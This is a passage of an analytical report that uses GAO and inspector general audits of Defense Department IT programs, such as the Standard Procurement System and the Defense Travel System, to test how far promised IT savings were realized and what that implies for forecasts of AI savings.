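# Promised and Realized Savings in Defense IT Programs, and What They Imply for Forecasts of AI Savings

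## What a promised saving is and how it is checked

Governments and companies now publish forecasts of how much money artificial intelligence (AI) will save them, but most of those forecasts are too recent to test. Earlier technology programs have longer records, and the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has one of the longest. For more than thirty years, its officials have justified large business and logistics systems partly by their expected savings, and auditors have gone back to check whether some of those savings arrived. How much of an announced AI saving should a reader expect to see, given what happened to those earlier promises? The answer depends on what officials mean by a saving, who calculated the figure, and whether anybody checked it afterwards.

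### The systems and why the Pentagon bought them

Most of the promises concern enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems. An ERP system is one software package that runs many functions of an organization, such as stock, purchasing, repair and accounting, on shared data. For example, a clerk records a delivery of spare parts once, and the purchasing office, the repair shop and the accountants all see the same entry. The new system is meant to replace an older one, called a legacy system, whose running cost should then disappear.

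*DOD Business Transformation* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, cites the Defense Department's own count of about 2,080 business systems. The department requested nearly $17.4 billion for them for fiscal year 2011, including about $12.2 billion to operate and maintain existing systems. Officials expected the new ERP systems to replace more than 500 legacy systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run.

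The department wanted ERP systems partly to save money and partly to produce accounts that an auditor could sign. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Previously Identified Deficiencies Not Corrected in the General Fund Enterprise Business System* (2011), auditors had declined every year to give an opinion on the Army's main accounts because the Army had no integrated financial system to draw them from. An ERP system can therefore be worth having even if its savings never come.

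Buying the software does not save anything by itself. *Enterprise Resource Planning Software*, a page of GAO's cost estimating guide, ties future savings to business process reengineering, which means redesigning how people work to fit the new system instead of altering the software to fit old habits. Staff have to change what they do, the change has to free up hours or stock or let somebody switch off an old system, and a budget officer then has to remove the money from the budget. A forecast assumes that all these steps will happen on time.

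### How a forecast comes about

The forecast appears in an economic analysis, the official document that compares a program's forecast costs and benefits. The Department of Defense's *Economic Analysis for Decision-making* (2015) sets out the procedure. The analyst first states the objective without assuming how to reach it, then lists the reasonable ways to do so. The analyst must consider carrying on as before (the "status quo") and modifying what the department already owns, as well as buying something new. For each option, the analyst estimates costs and benefits year by year.

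Because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, the analyst multiplies each year's figure by a discount factor:

F = 1 / (1 + i)^n

where i is the discount rate, which follows the government's cost of borrowing, and n is the number of years ahead. At 3 percent, $100 million saved in year ten counts as about $74 million today. The sum of the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs is the net present value, and the analyst ranks the options by it. Where an assumption is uncertain, the analyst repeats the calculation with other values to see whether the ranking changes. The finished document should show every calculation and source down to the most basic inputs, so that an outsider can audit it. A new system costs money first and saves it later, so much of the result rests on the distant years, about which the analyst knows least.

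Defense programs prepare economic analyses to get approval. Large programs need approval at several points. Milestone A allows planning and early technology work, Milestone B allows product development, and a later decision allows the system to go out to all its users. Boards that review technology investments have also required a case that the program is worth its cost, and the program's own office has often written it. For the Logistics Modernization Program, an ERP system for the Army's repair depots and arsenals, GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2013) traces the savings forecast to a 2009 study that the program office prepared and the Army's cost office reviewed, so that an investment review board could certify the system. The program office was therefore estimating the savings used to justify its own program. Review by an outside cost office is a real check on this conflict of interest. *Defense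 Business Systems (DBS)*, from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, describes a larger role for such an office, in which a cost agency now supports the choice among solutions on the basis of an economic analysis.

The procedure covers what happens afterwards in much less detail. Department of Defense rules exclude benefits already received from the comparison of options, just as they exclude money already spent. This makes sense for a choice about the future, since neither can change. But it also lets an analyst update an economic analysis and rank the options correctly without ever comparing the first forecast with the result. White House budget guidance calls for agencies to go back and verify expected benefits, as GAO pointed out to the Army.

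### Three kinds of saving

A **budget saving** is money removed from a budget because of the program. The U.S. Air Force's *Economic Analysis* (2019), a manual the service's analysts must follow, defines a saving strictly as a reduction in the funding that an approved and funded program requires. The U.S. Army's *Army Cost Benefit Analysis Guide* (2013) defines it more loosely as a cost reduction that lets a manager move funds to something else, so the total budget need not fall.

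A **cost avoidance** is spending that did not occur but that someone says would have been needed without the program. No ledger can show it, because nobody made the purchase. Its size depends on how convincingly someone can argue what would have been spent otherwise.

A **staff-time saving** is hours of work freed, converted to money at a wage rate, whether or not any budget falls. Official practice differs most on this kind of saving. The U.S. Army counts productivity improvements, meaning less staff time and effort for a task, as financial benefits measured in dollars, and adds that in most cases they also lead to a saving or a cost avoidance. The U.S. Air Force tells its analysts to report freed time in hours, because converting it to dollars may mislead a decision maker into seeing "actual dollar cash flows."

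In an invented supply office with ten clerks, new software frees 180 hours a year for each clerk, or 1,800 hours in all, which is about one clerk's working year. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $90,000.

| What happens to the 1,800 hours | Under the Air Force manual | Under the Army guide |
|---|---|---|
| All ten clerks stay and do other work | 1,800 hours, no dollars | $90,000 productivity improvement |
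| The office deletes one post | $90,000 saving | $90,000 saving |
| The office does without an eleventh clerk whom it needed but had no funding for | $90,000 cost avoidance | $90,000 cost avoidance |

In the first row, an Army analyst would value the freed hour at $50 and an Air Force analyst would give the same hour no dollar value. Neither is mistaken, because the ten clerks may use the time to clear a backlog or catch errors they used to miss, which has value, but the payroll does not change. Cutting the office's budget by $90,000 because of the forecast would leave it unable to pay a clerk who still works there.

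The choice of comparison can also blur the categories. Suppose the funded budget for a task is $10 million a year, the analyst believes the task really needs $13 million, and the new system would do it for $8 million. Under U.S. Air Force rules, the budget saving is $2 million and the other $3 million is cost avoidance, because nobody had approved that money. An agency could truthfully announce $5 million in "savings and cost avoidance", and readers couldn't tell from the announcement that the Treasury could get back only $2 million.

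### Baseline, life-cycle cost and realization rate

Testing a forecast requires a **baseline**, a measurement of costs or performance before the system arrives, to compare with later results. The baseline should cover the amount of work done as well as total spending. If an invented depot repaired 100 engines for $10 million before the new system and 80 engines for $9 million after it, spending fell by $1 million, but the cost of each repair rose from $100,000 to $112,500. Without a record of how many engines the depot used to repair, the drop in spending would look like a success.

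A promised saving is weighed against the system's **life-cycle cost**, the cost of building, fielding and running it over its whole planned life. This can be several times the price on the main contract. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported an estimated life-cycle cost of $2.4 billion for the General Fund Enterprise Business System, the Army's new accounting system, compared with $636.7 million for the contract to design and install it.

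The **realization rate** compares result with promise:

Realization rate = savings shown to have occurred ÷ savings forecast for the same period

If a program was forecast to save $200 million by 2012 and the records prove savings of $50 million by then, the rate is 25 percent. Both figures have to cover the same years, because a system delivered five years late may still save the forecast amount, only later. They also have to measure the same kind of saving. Freed hours cannot count toward a forecast of budget cuts. The rate leaves out cost, so a program could realize every dollar it promised and still lose money if its life-cycle cost had doubled.

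### Who checks, and with what

GAO audits the department from outside, and the inspector general audits it from within. Congress can request an audit, as it did for both GAO reports above, or require one. According to GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2005 requires the department to report to congressional committees every year on modernizing its business systems and directs GAO to review each report. This modernization has been on GAO's list of high-risk government programs since 1995.

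Auditors can examine a forecast before there are any results. In 2008 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Army had justified its new accounting system with an "unrealistic economic analysis." The Army had derived $1.4 billion in cost savings from unsupported and incomplete cost estimates, and had used an inappropriate method to estimate a further $3.9 billion in benefits. The program office produced a new analysis in November 2009, but the inspector general found that it still left out the cost of moving data into the new system and gave no adequate figures for connecting it to 55 others. It also counted the cost of keeping old systems running for their leftover data as part of the status quo, although that cost arises only once the new system arrives. This makes the status quo look more expensive and the new system look cheaper. These flaws weaken the forecast but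 do not establish what the system went on to save.

Checking the outcome is harder because auditors seldom measure savings themselves. They rely on the agency's evidence, so they can find little if the agency kept no records. For the Logistics Modernization Program, GAO asked Army officials what benefits they could document, but did not test the method behind the forecast.

Auditors also cannot compel anyone to start keeping them. They make recommendations, and the department often agrees but does not act. By GAO's 2010 report, the department had not fully implemented 14 of the 19 recommendations GAO made on ERP programs between 2007 and 2009. In its follow-up to *DOD Business Transformation* (2010), GAO closed a recommendation on the accounting system's schedule as not implemented, because by 2015 the schedule was about to expire. Measurement also remains incomplete. *DOD Efforts to Buy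 and Maintain IT Systems Are Billions Over Budget* (2025) found that 5 of 19 business systems with active investments did not collect or did not report key performance measures.

### Three verdicts

A promise of savings is confirmed when somebody has counted the savings, against a baseline or in a budget, and found roughly the forecast sum. It is contradicted when the evidence shows that the savings fell well short or could not have occurred. For example, the Defense Department ended development of an Air Force logistics system in December 2012, so the system could not deliver the savings forecast in its economic analysis.

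The remaining possible finding is that nobody measured the saving. The Army expected the Logistics Modernization Program to bring more than $750 million in financial benefits by fiscal year 2012. When GAO asked about the results, Army officials had no accurate process for tracking the benefits. They said the benefits would be difficult to calculate afterwards because the Army had set no performance baseline before the system went in, and because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had made the depots' workload fluctuate. At 12 of the 14 sites GAO visited, officials either saw no financial benefit they could quantify or had no documents to prove one. GAO called the extent of the benefits unknown.

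That does not mean the savings were zero. Staff at the same sites described real improvements, such as answering in minutes a question about war reserves that used to take three weeks, and some of these may have saved money. The true figure could be anywhere from close to nothing to most of the $750 million.

The overall realization rate depends heavily on how an analyst treats programs whose savings nobody measured. Suppose three programs each forecast $100 million in savings. Auditors can document $60 million for one and $20 million for another, and nobody measured the third. Counting the third as zero gives an overall rate of 27 percent, and counting it as a full success gives 60 percent. Leaving it out gives 40 percent, but this assumes that programs with records resemble those without them. They may differ, because managers with good results have a reason to measure them, which would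 push the measured rate up, while auditors spend much of their time on programs already in trouble, which would push it down.

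## Corporate Information Management and the Standard Procurement System

Some of the department's largest early savings forecasts were not based on any actual system. In October 1989 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Corporate Information Management (CIM), an initiative to replace the separate business systems of the Army, Navy, Air Force and defense agencies with shared software. The department was spending about $9 billion a year on its information systems and, according to GAO's *CIM Initiative Faces Significant Challenges* (1991), had more than 30 payroll systems for civilian employees alone. Officials expected CIM to save $2.2 billion over fiscal years 1991 to 1995, after paying for the new software.

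### How the Pentagon arrived at $2.2 billion

A House subcommittee asked GAO to find the basis for this figure. GAO's *Defense ADP* (1991; ADP stands for automated data processing) reports that little documentation existed, so the auditors pieced the calculation together mostly from interviews.

Staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense began with the $9.2 billion annual budget for information systems. The budget documents did not separate the cost of developing new systems from running costs, so the staff applied a formula based on past spending patterns, which put development at about 43 percent, or $3.9 billion. They assumed this sum would stay the same for five years, then judged how much of it the department could save each year if the services stopped building their own versions of the same software.

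After the Air Force showed that more of its budget went to command and control systems that CIM would not standardize, the staff gave it some money back. Finally, they judged that the department would need about a third of the savings to build the standard systems.

| Fiscal year | Share of development spending assumed saved, before the Air Force adjustment | Cut from services and agencies ($ million) | Set aside for standard systems ($ million) | Net saving ($ million) |
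|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 8.0% | 288 | 100 | 188 |
| 1992 | 16.1% | 578 | 220 | 358 |
| 1993 | 23.8% | 851 | 320 | 531 |
| 1994 | 24.2% | 868 | 323 | 545 |
| 1995 | 24.7% | 885 | 329 | 556 |
| Total | | 3,470 | 1,292 | 2,178 |

Nobody had counted the duplicate projects or estimated what a standard payroll or supply system would cost. The staff told GAO that they had been too rushed, because the savings had to go into a wider package of management reforms. They left the services to find the duplicates. The Army and the Navy each received a five-year cut of about $1,218 million, which suggests that nobody based the cuts on the software each was building.

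The services also disputed the starting figure. Their own budget documents for 1991 showed $2.1 billion for development and modernization, not $3.9 billion. If they were right and spending stayed at that level, the 1995 cut would have been 42 percent of their development money instead of roughly a quarter.

Defense officials did not contest GAO's account and acknowledged that the estimate, like many others in the same package of reforms, rested on management judgment. They said they had since begun analyzing which systems to eliminate. The package was supposed to save about $39 billion over the same five years. GAO reviewed $24.5 billion of that for its *Defense Management Report* and found that about 82 percent rested primarily on management judgment. GAO added that the savings might still occur. Experienced managers can guess well, but an outsider cannot check a guess in advance or work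 out afterwards which assumption failed.

### Cutting the budgets first

The department reduced the services' planned budgets for 1991 to 1995 by the forecast amounts before it knew whether the guess was right. It did so partly to push the services into finding and stopping duplicate projects. This is the earliest case in this report of officials taking a saving out of budgets before anyone had built the system that was supposed to produce it.

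The services would probably have volunteered few cuts if asked, since each had an interest in keeping its own software. Senior service officials told GAO that CIM would not deliver standard systems for 8 to 10 years, and they were reluctant to stop their own projects in the meantime. The Pentagon's central staff wanted the services to choose which projects to end, while the services wanted criteria from the central staff.

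Officials told GAO that the services were not taking all of the 1991 cut from development in the business areas CIM covered. They expected to cut development first, then maintenance of existing systems, and then perhaps personnel, facilities or command and control. By November 1990, officials could name only two projects canceled outright because of CIM, and the department had planned before CIM began to end both.

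By 1992 the goal for Corporate Information Management had grown to $36 billion in savings by 1997, most of it now expected to come from business process reengineering. A panel of industry and defense experts had advised the Defense Department to simplify its work before choosing software. GAO's *Defense ADP* (1992) found that it had instead picked 27 existing systems for department-wide use before analyzing the work they would support. The department had also spent more than $20 million developing a supply depot system that it then dropped. After nearly three years, GAO saw no discernible progress toward the savings goal.

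Defense officials generally disagreed with these conclusions. They said the panel's model was advisory and that following it strictly would mean working out every possible saving before installing anything. That would be very slow, so the objection is fair, but it does not explain how the department could know that the systems it had already chosen were worth their cost without finishing the analysis.

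Two years later, GAO's *Defense Management* (1994) reported that the department knew neither how much it had spent on CIM nor how much it had saved. The department was not tracking savings, and because the armed forces were shrinking, lower spending could reflect a smaller workload. Some areas, such as health care and supply distribution, had made progress. Officials also forecast nearly $800 million in savings from three existing finance systems they had chosen for use across the department. But CIM's actual savings remain unknown, and they could have been considerable.

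### The Standard Procurement System

One branch of CIM produced a system whose economic analysis auditors could follow over several years. The department's procurement director formed a CIM council in 1991 to improve how the department wrote and managed contracts. The council first planned to spread existing software across the department, then decided this would take too long and a commercial product could meet most of its needs. The Standard Procurement System (SPS) program began in November 1994, and in April 1997 the department hired American Management Systems to adapt its commercial contract-writing software. Officials planned for SPS to serve about 43,000 users at 1,100 sites.

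Officials originally justified SPS as a replacement for 76 legacy systems and manual processes, and the expected savings came partly from switching off the old systems. According to the Defense Department Inspector General's *Allegations to the Defense Hotline Concerning the Standard Procurement System* (1996), about 70 legacy systems cost roughly $300 million a year to run. Officials also promised more productive staff, common procedures and fewer "problem disbursements", payments that nobody can match to a contract.

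The department prepared an economic analysis in 1995 and updated it in 1997 and 2000. GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (2001) gives the results, but for the 1995 analysis it reports only that benefits exceeded costs.

| | 1995 analysis | 1997 update | 2000 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle cost | Not given | $2.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Benefits | Not given | $1.8 billion, from 22 sources | $1.4 billion, from 19 sources |
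| Benefits as a share of cost | Not given | 62% | 37% |
| Net present value | Positive | About –$174 million | About –$655 million |

GAO calculated the two negative values from the department's own estimates. They are much smaller than the $1.1 billion and $2.3 billion gaps between cost and benefit. Discounting alone is unlikely to explain this, and GAO does not reconcile the figures, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact amounts.

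### Why the benefits shrank

The 2000 update no longer counted a reduction in unmatched payments as a benefit because the services and agencies said that SPS would not fully solve the problem.

The plan to retire old systems also shrank. When GAO asked in 2001, the program manager surveyed the department and found 55 legacy contracting systems. Of these, 45 were still running, and SPS would replace only 10 to 12. Another official said that SPS had always been meant to replace just 14 major systems. Nobody had adjusted the 2000 update for the smaller number of replacements, so even $1.4 billion was probably too high.

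Costs rose partly because the product needed far more modification than officials had expected. In 1996 they thought vendors' software would meet 60 to 75 percent of the department's requirements. The program manager later told GAO that the product the department chose had met 45 percent, and that the department knew this at the time. Experts generally advise against changing more than 10 to 15 percent of a commercial product, because beyond that a custom system is usually cheaper. The modifications also helped delay full operation from March 2000 to September 2003, which postponed the benefits.

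Even the $3.7 billion cost estimate was questionable, because analysts had updated only the program office's own costs, which made up 13 percent of the total. They carried most of the rest forward from 1997 and adjusted it for inflation.

The program continued despite its poor results because the figures officials used to approve it looked better. The summary return-on-investment calculation counted only the program office's costs and left out what the services and agencies would spend to install and run SPS. Program officials argued that the services would have bought new computers anyway and that extra training was optional, but some service and agency officials told GAO they were buying equipment solely for SPS. In any case, the 2000 update came after leaders had decided to increase the program's funding, and the official responsible for reviewing it described his check as perfunctory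 at best.

### The department's defense

The department rejected GAO's finding that further investment was unjustified. Its deputy chief information officer wrote that the existing analysis was sufficient and that justifying each software release separately would be "inefficient, costly, and overly intrusive."

The department had a better argument when it compared SPS with the old systems, since it needed some way to write contracts. By its 2000 figures, SPS would cost about $17 million more than keeping those systems but provide about $390 million more in benefits. GAO accepted that SPS compared favorably with the old systems on these figures, but maintained that SPS's costs still exceeded its benefits.

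The department was right to compare SPS with the status quo for the narrow purpose of choosing an option. Program officials told GAO that the SPS cost estimates included the expense of running old systems, though they could not say how much. If so, GAO's negative values partly reflect spending that the department would have faced without SPS. But the comparison favors SPS only if the old systems are retired, and the number due to be replaced had fallen from 76 to no more than 14. The comparison also left out the cost of three software releases that officials had added to the plan.

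At a hearing in February 2002, Gary Thurston of the Defense Contract Management Agency testified that SPS still had a net positive return, that it handled about a third of the department's contracting actions, and that four major old systems had been retired (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Standard Procurement System*, 2003). But GAO listed two systems as fully retired and two as partly retired, and said that the department did not know how much it had saved by retiring them (Willemssen, *DOD's Standard Procurement System*, 2002).

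Evidence from users was also mixed. Nextgov's *Falling short of the paperless standard* (2001) reported an inspector general's survey in which just over half of respondents saw no productivity gain from the latest version of SPS. The department's procurement director disputed the inspector general's report. At the hearing, Deputy Inspector General Robert Lieberman said that SPS seemed to work well for small purchases, which make up most contracts by number, and had performed well in a military exercise in Thailand. Neither the survey nor the exercise measured the benefits in dollars.

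The program office tried to measure the Standard Procurement System's benefits in 2000, but it did not use a statistically valid sample, and it collected opinions instead of measuring performance against the promised benefits. Nobody had a full record of costs, so Willemssen could establish only that the department had spent at least $511.6 million by September 2001.

By early 2002 the department had dropped the last two planned releases, including the one for complex weapons contracts. The Air Force had not committed to installing the software, and the department's school system had chosen another product because it found SPS too expensive. The department also promised new economic analyses and better performance measures. By the department's own later estimates, the original forecast had failed, but the savings SPS had actually produced by then are unknown.

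### What an advance saving proves

Under CIM, officials cut budgets by the $2.2 billion the program was forecast to save. If those cuts held, CIM would have a realization rate of 100 percent even with no standard system in operation. That rate would not measure whether the software saved money, because officials had ordered the cuts. To know whether CIM had saved anything, someone would have had to record what the services stopped buying. Ending a duplicate payroll project saves money, while skipping maintenance on the existing payroll system may only postpone the expense.

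Forecast savings helped win approval for SPS, but nobody was then responsible for delivering them. The program manager told GAO that the program office's job was to acquire and deploy the system, and officials in the chief information officer's office said no rule required them to check the benefits. Nobody lost money if the savings failed to appear, so there was little reason to check for them.

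Cutting a budget before the savings arrive gives someone a reason to care whether they are real, but the people who bear the risk are usually not the ones who made the forecast. The services had to absorb the CIM cuts whether or not the central staff had guessed correctly, and the Army later planned to cut budgets in the same way, based on the savings forecast for its Logistics Modernization Program. When an agency announces that a saving is already in its budget, the budget is evidence that someone made a cut, but whether the technology made up for the cut depends on what happened to the work afterwards.

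## The Defense Travel System

Until the mid-1990s, Defense Department staff planned official trips with paper forms and telephone calls. In January 1995 a department task force reported that travel offices concentrated on enforcing rigid rules, had fallen behind commercial practice and relied on systems that did not share data. That December the department set up a program office to buy a single department-wide system, the Defense Travel System (DTS). Travelers would use it to get trips approved, book flights, hotels and cars, and file vouchers to claim their expenses. DTS was meant for temporary trips, about 3 million a year, and not for permanent moves between posts.

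In May 1998 the department hired BDM International to install DTS at about 11,000 sites by April 2002, for an estimated $264 million. Tests at Whiteman Air Force Base in late 2000 exposed serious failures, and in January 2006 GAO reported that full deployment had been delayed to September 2006.

In September 2003, the department finished an economic analysis that forecast net savings of $56.4 million a year. GAO's *Defense Travel System* (2006) traced the two largest savings in that forecast to the assumptions behind them.

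### The 2003 forecast

The forecast covered fiscal years 2009 to 2016, in constant 2003 dollars.

| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer staff to process vouchers | 54.1 |
| Lower travel agents' fees | 31.0 |
| Records management | 19.8 |
| Old systems switched off | 14.5 |
| Travel agency contracts and central billing | 4.1 |
| **Total savings** | **123.5** |
| Help desk and related support | –36.8 |
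| System operations | –21.5 |
| Program office | –8.8 |
| **Net saving** | **56.4** |

The net saving is the difference between two larger sums, so it is sensitive to small errors in either. If total savings fell 10 percent short, the net saving would fall by 22 percent.

Department rules called for an independent check of the life-cycle cost estimate, but nobody carried one out. The Pentagon's Office of Program Analysis and Evaluation told GAO that it lacked the data for one. It had also raised concerns about a July 2003 version of the analysis, and the program office had not resolved them by September. In December the department's chief information officer approved full deployment anyway, with funding of about $564 million.

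### Clerks who moved to other work

The analysis assumed that DTS would cut the manual work of processing vouchers, so the department would need fewer clerks. This was supposed to save $54.1 million a year, including $12.9 million in the Navy and $11.3 million in the Air Force.

DTS officials in both services told GAO that they did not expect to cut staff and would move them to other duties. The Navy's program officials wrote that the Navy had identified no positions to cut and "conceivably will not recommend" any. The Naval Cost Analysis Division, which checks the Navy's cost estimates, said the Navy would see no tangible saving in personnel costs. In October 2003, two months before the approval, it reported that it could not validate about 40 percent of the Navy's costs in the estimate because credible documents were missing. While the program office was preparing the analysis, both services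 warned it that the benefits were unrealistic.

GAO therefore found no support for $24.2 million of the staff savings. The Army's $16 million and the defense agencies' $6.3 million were harder to judge. The Army and many of the agencies pay the Defense Finance and Accounting Service to process their vouchers, and the service's officials could not estimate the savings because they did not know where the freed clerks would go. They expected to move some to a new payroll program. GAO accepted that this would lower spending, because the service would otherwise have had to hire people for those jobs.

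The department's savings therefore depend on where each clerk goes. Suppose DTS frees 100 clerks who cost $60,000 a year each, a nominal saving of $6 million a year. Twenty leave and nobody replaces them, 30 fill payroll jobs that the finance service was about to hire for, and 50 join offices that had no vacancies. The department then spends $3 million a year less than it otherwise would have.

David Chu, the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, strongly objected to GAO's finding. He wrote that GAO had called the savings unrealistic "merely because savings were applied to compelling, unfunded needs," and that accepting this reasoning would discourage the behavior the department should promote. As an example, he said the department was enlarging its Special Forces without a net increase in manpower.

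Chu was right that moving a clerk to more urgent work is a benefit, and some moves could count as cost avoidance. But the economic analysis had presented $54.1 million as an annual dollar saving. To defend that figure, Chu needed to show which jobs the clerks had taken and what those jobs would have cost. His letter did neither, and it gave no evidence that the Special Forces had grown because of DTS. GAO replied that the department had provided no new data to counter its finding. Two GAO officials repeated the point to a Senate subcommittee in November 2006 (Williams and Rhodes 2006, *Defense Travel System*).

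GAO also concluded somewhat more than its evidence supported. It called the whole $54.1 million unrealistic because none of the military services could validate a reduction in staff. Yet it had agreed that moving clerks into payroll jobs would save money, so part of the Army's and the agencies' share may have been real.

### A percentage borrowed from another company

The department paid travel agents a fee for each ticket under most of its contracts. The analysis assumed that 70 percent of airline tickets booked through DTS would be "no touch", requiring little or no work from an agent, and that these would each cost about $13.50 less in fees. Multiplying these figures by the expected number of tickets gave estimated savings of $31 million a year.

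GAO asked for the travel data behind the 70 percent figure, but the program office had none. Its only support was what GAO called an article in a trade publication, which GAO's footnote identifies as an American Express news release dated August 11, 2003, about a month before the department finished the analysis. The release described one private company's experience and did not mention DTS.

An organization with no results of its own can reasonably use a figure from elsewhere if its travelers, rules and software resemble those of the source. The program office offered no evidence that its own did. It also skipped the required sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how the result changed if the figure was wrong.

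By 2005 the department had awarded one contract with the new type of fee, covering mainly Air Force, Army and defense agency travel in a group of Midwestern and Plains states. GAO examined that year's vouchers and found a no-touch rate of at most 47 percent. The fee was $10 to $12 lower for each no-touch ticket, so the new pricing saved money, but less than forecast.

Program officials were uncertain why the rate was so low but suggested that some travelers were uncomfortable with the system. GAO found that the system's limited data on hotels and rental cars was another likely reason. Booking a flight in DTS was fairly easy, but a traveler who then called the agent to book a room triggered the higher fee, which eliminated the saving on the flight.

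The analysis credited the Navy with about $7.5 million of the forecast $31 million by applying the other services' average fee per ticket. But the Navy paid its agents a flat management fee whether or not they handled a booking, and its officials were considering keeping that arrangement.

The 2005 results allow a rough correction of the forecast. Removing the Navy leaves $23.5 million. Replacing 70 percent with 47 percent reduces this to about $15.8 million, and using the actual difference in fees reduces it to between $12 million and $14 million, less than half the forecast. This estimate assumes that other regions would have done no better, though travelers might have needed less help as they got used to DTS.

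At GAO's request, the program office calculated that DTS needed a no-touch rate of 35 percent to break even if everything else in the analysis held. The 47 percent rate is higher than that, but the calculation also assumes the $54.1 million in staff savings. Lowering the rate from 70 to 35 percent would remove about $15.5 million a year in fee savings, so the forecast savings could fall by roughly that much before DTS missed its break-even point. Without the $24.2 million in unsupported Air Force and Navy staff savings, DTS would probably have missed that point even at 70 percent.

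That margin is much smaller than the $56.4 million net saving, presumably because the break-even calculation also counts the cost of building the system. GAO does not explain the difference.

### How many people used it

The fee and staff savings both depended on travelers using DTS. The program office reported monthly rates of use, but calculated them by comparing the vouchers DTS processed with a 2003 estimate of how many each site would produce. Other counts show lower use.

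| Service | Program office's average, October 2005 to April 2006 | Share of vouchers going through DTS in other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 53% | 32% at sites with DTS, October 2004 to February 2005 |
| Navy | 30% | About 17% of all vouchers, March 2006 |
| Air Force | 39% | 21% of routine trips at sites with DTS, January to June 2005 |

The Army and Navy shares are calculated from voucher counts that GAO published, and the Air Force share comes from an internal review by the finance service. The Army and Air Force counts are earlier than the program office's, so growing use of DTS may explain some of the gap. The Navy count covers a month for which the program office reported 39 percent, but it includes vouchers that DTS could not process.

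The measured rate of DTS use can depend heavily on which vouchers are counted. At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in December 2005, DTS processed 2,880 vouchers and an older system processed 2,307. Air Force officials thought that only 338 of the older system's vouchers belonged in DTS. DTS therefore handled 56 percent of all vouchers but 89 percent of those that officials thought it should have handled.

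Only the Air Force tried to collect both numbers, and nobody verified them. The Navy's figures also included at least 33 nonexistent sites, each recorded as having no use. Program officials agreed that their rates were based on incomplete data, and GAO warned that the rates could be too high or too low. *Defense Travel System* (Williams, 2008) gave Congress the same averages with the same warning. Use was probably well below the level needed to meet the forecast, but nobody could say by how much.

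Officials in all three services blamed poor training. Army officials also described DTS as complex, especially for people who rarely traveled, and said that the help desk could not solve users' problems.

Meanwhile the department was paying for old and new systems at once. In January 2006 GAO reported that at least 31 legacy travel systems were still running. Some were still needed because they handled permanent moves, but others duplicated DTS. Each service paid for its own systems, and the DTS program office had no authority to shut them down.

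The finance service charged the Army $34 for each voucher that clerks processed by hand and $2.22 for each one that came through DTS. In five months, at sites that already had DTS, the Army sent in 177,000 vouchers for manual processing and paid about $5.6 million more than it would have paid through DTS. Using DTS would have saved the Army that money, but it would have saved money for the department as a whole only if the finance service had then spent less on clerks.

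Under the 1998 contract, the DTS contractor was to receive $20 per user and $5.27 per voucher, so it would earn more when more people used the system. By 2006 the department was instead paying an upfront price to own it. According to Government Executive's *GAO questions savings estimates for Defense Travel System* (2006), Senator Tom Coburn secured an amendment to a defense bill that would have forced the department to pay a fixed fee for each service.

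A week after GAO's report, Air Force Colonel Lynne Hamilton-Jones, who ran the program office, defended the system, saying that "DTS works" and was available around the clock (Gilmore, 2006, *Defense Travel System Evolves to Better Serve Customers*). The department continued to use it.

### The failed replacement

By 2018 the department wanted to replace DTS and chose SAP Concur, a maker of business travel software, to build a prototype. Officials forecast in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Award to Reform its Travel System* that the new system would save over 2 million people more than 10 million hours a year in booking travel. This is about five hours per person, too little for any office to cut a post. The same difficulty affects claims about the time generative AI saves.

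In September 2021 the department awarded SAP Concur a contract worth up to $374 million, without competition, for the finished system, MyTravel. In its justification, the department predicted a lower cost per trip, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2023). In October 2022 the department ordered the defense agencies that already had MyTravel to use it. The order did not cover the Army, Navy and Air Force, which made most of the trips, because their finance systems were not linked to MyTravel.

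The department canceled MyTravel in May 2023, after spending more than $20 million, and sent its users back to DTS. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a spokesperson first blamed low travel volume but gave no data, and public records showed travel rising as of 2022. Federal News Network's *Pentagon officials facing more heat over decision to cancel MyTravel* reported the fuller explanation that Jeffrey Register, who directed the department's human resources agency, later gave Congress. He said use was below 12 percent at the end of April 2023, partly because the defense agencies had been slow to resume travel after the pandemic. The military services had also made no firm commitment on when they would connect their finance systems.

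In January 2026 GAO attributed MyTravel's cancellation to weak central leadership, poor program management, too little contact with the services and a failure to involve them in setting requirements. The Army, for example, gave its views on key features only after MyTravel was operating. The department had also not set a date for shutting down DTS, so users had little reason to leave it.

DTS is still in use in 2026. In May, the Department of Defense's *Update to DTS Payment Processing System* (2026) told travelers that new software would take over paying their claims. The department also plans a six-year upgrade of DTS, starting in fiscal year 2027.

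The savings that DTS produced between 2009 and 2016 are unknown. In January 2006, GAO recommended that the department monitor how many vouchers bypassed DTS and what they cost to process. Twenty years later, officials told GAO that they had never developed a way to count these vouchers and did not plan to.

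## The Army's Logistics Modernization Program

Like the managers of the Defense Travel System, the Army kept no adequate record of what its Logistics Modernization Program (LMP) saved, but it later announced a total, which they did not. In 2013, officials told GAO that they could not put a total on the benefits of LMP, the ERP system for the Army's repair depots, arsenals and ammunition sites. In 2016, officials at the same command said it had saved $6 billion.

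### What the system does and how long it took

The Army uses LMP to manage its central stock of spare parts and the workshops that overhaul its equipment. When a depot plans to overhaul 50 trucks, the software uses the truck's parts list to calculate the parts needed, compares them with the stock on hand, and recommends that a buyer order the rest by a certain date. The Army expected LMP to shrink its stocks, speed up repairs, and let it switch off two systems more than 30 years old.

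The software's recommendations are only as accurate as its records. The Army buys too much if a parts list includes items that mechanics never use, and it buys parts it already owns if the stock record omits them.

The Army began the program in 1999 and planned to finish by June 2004. The first sites, Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania and a command that manages communications equipment, switched over in July 2003. Some part records gave the unit as "box" instead of "each", and the Army received far more parts than it wanted. The depot also struggled to bill its customers. GAO told Congress that in one billing cycle in January 2007, 146 orders worth about $5.4 million went unbilled and the new system showed overcharges on another 308.

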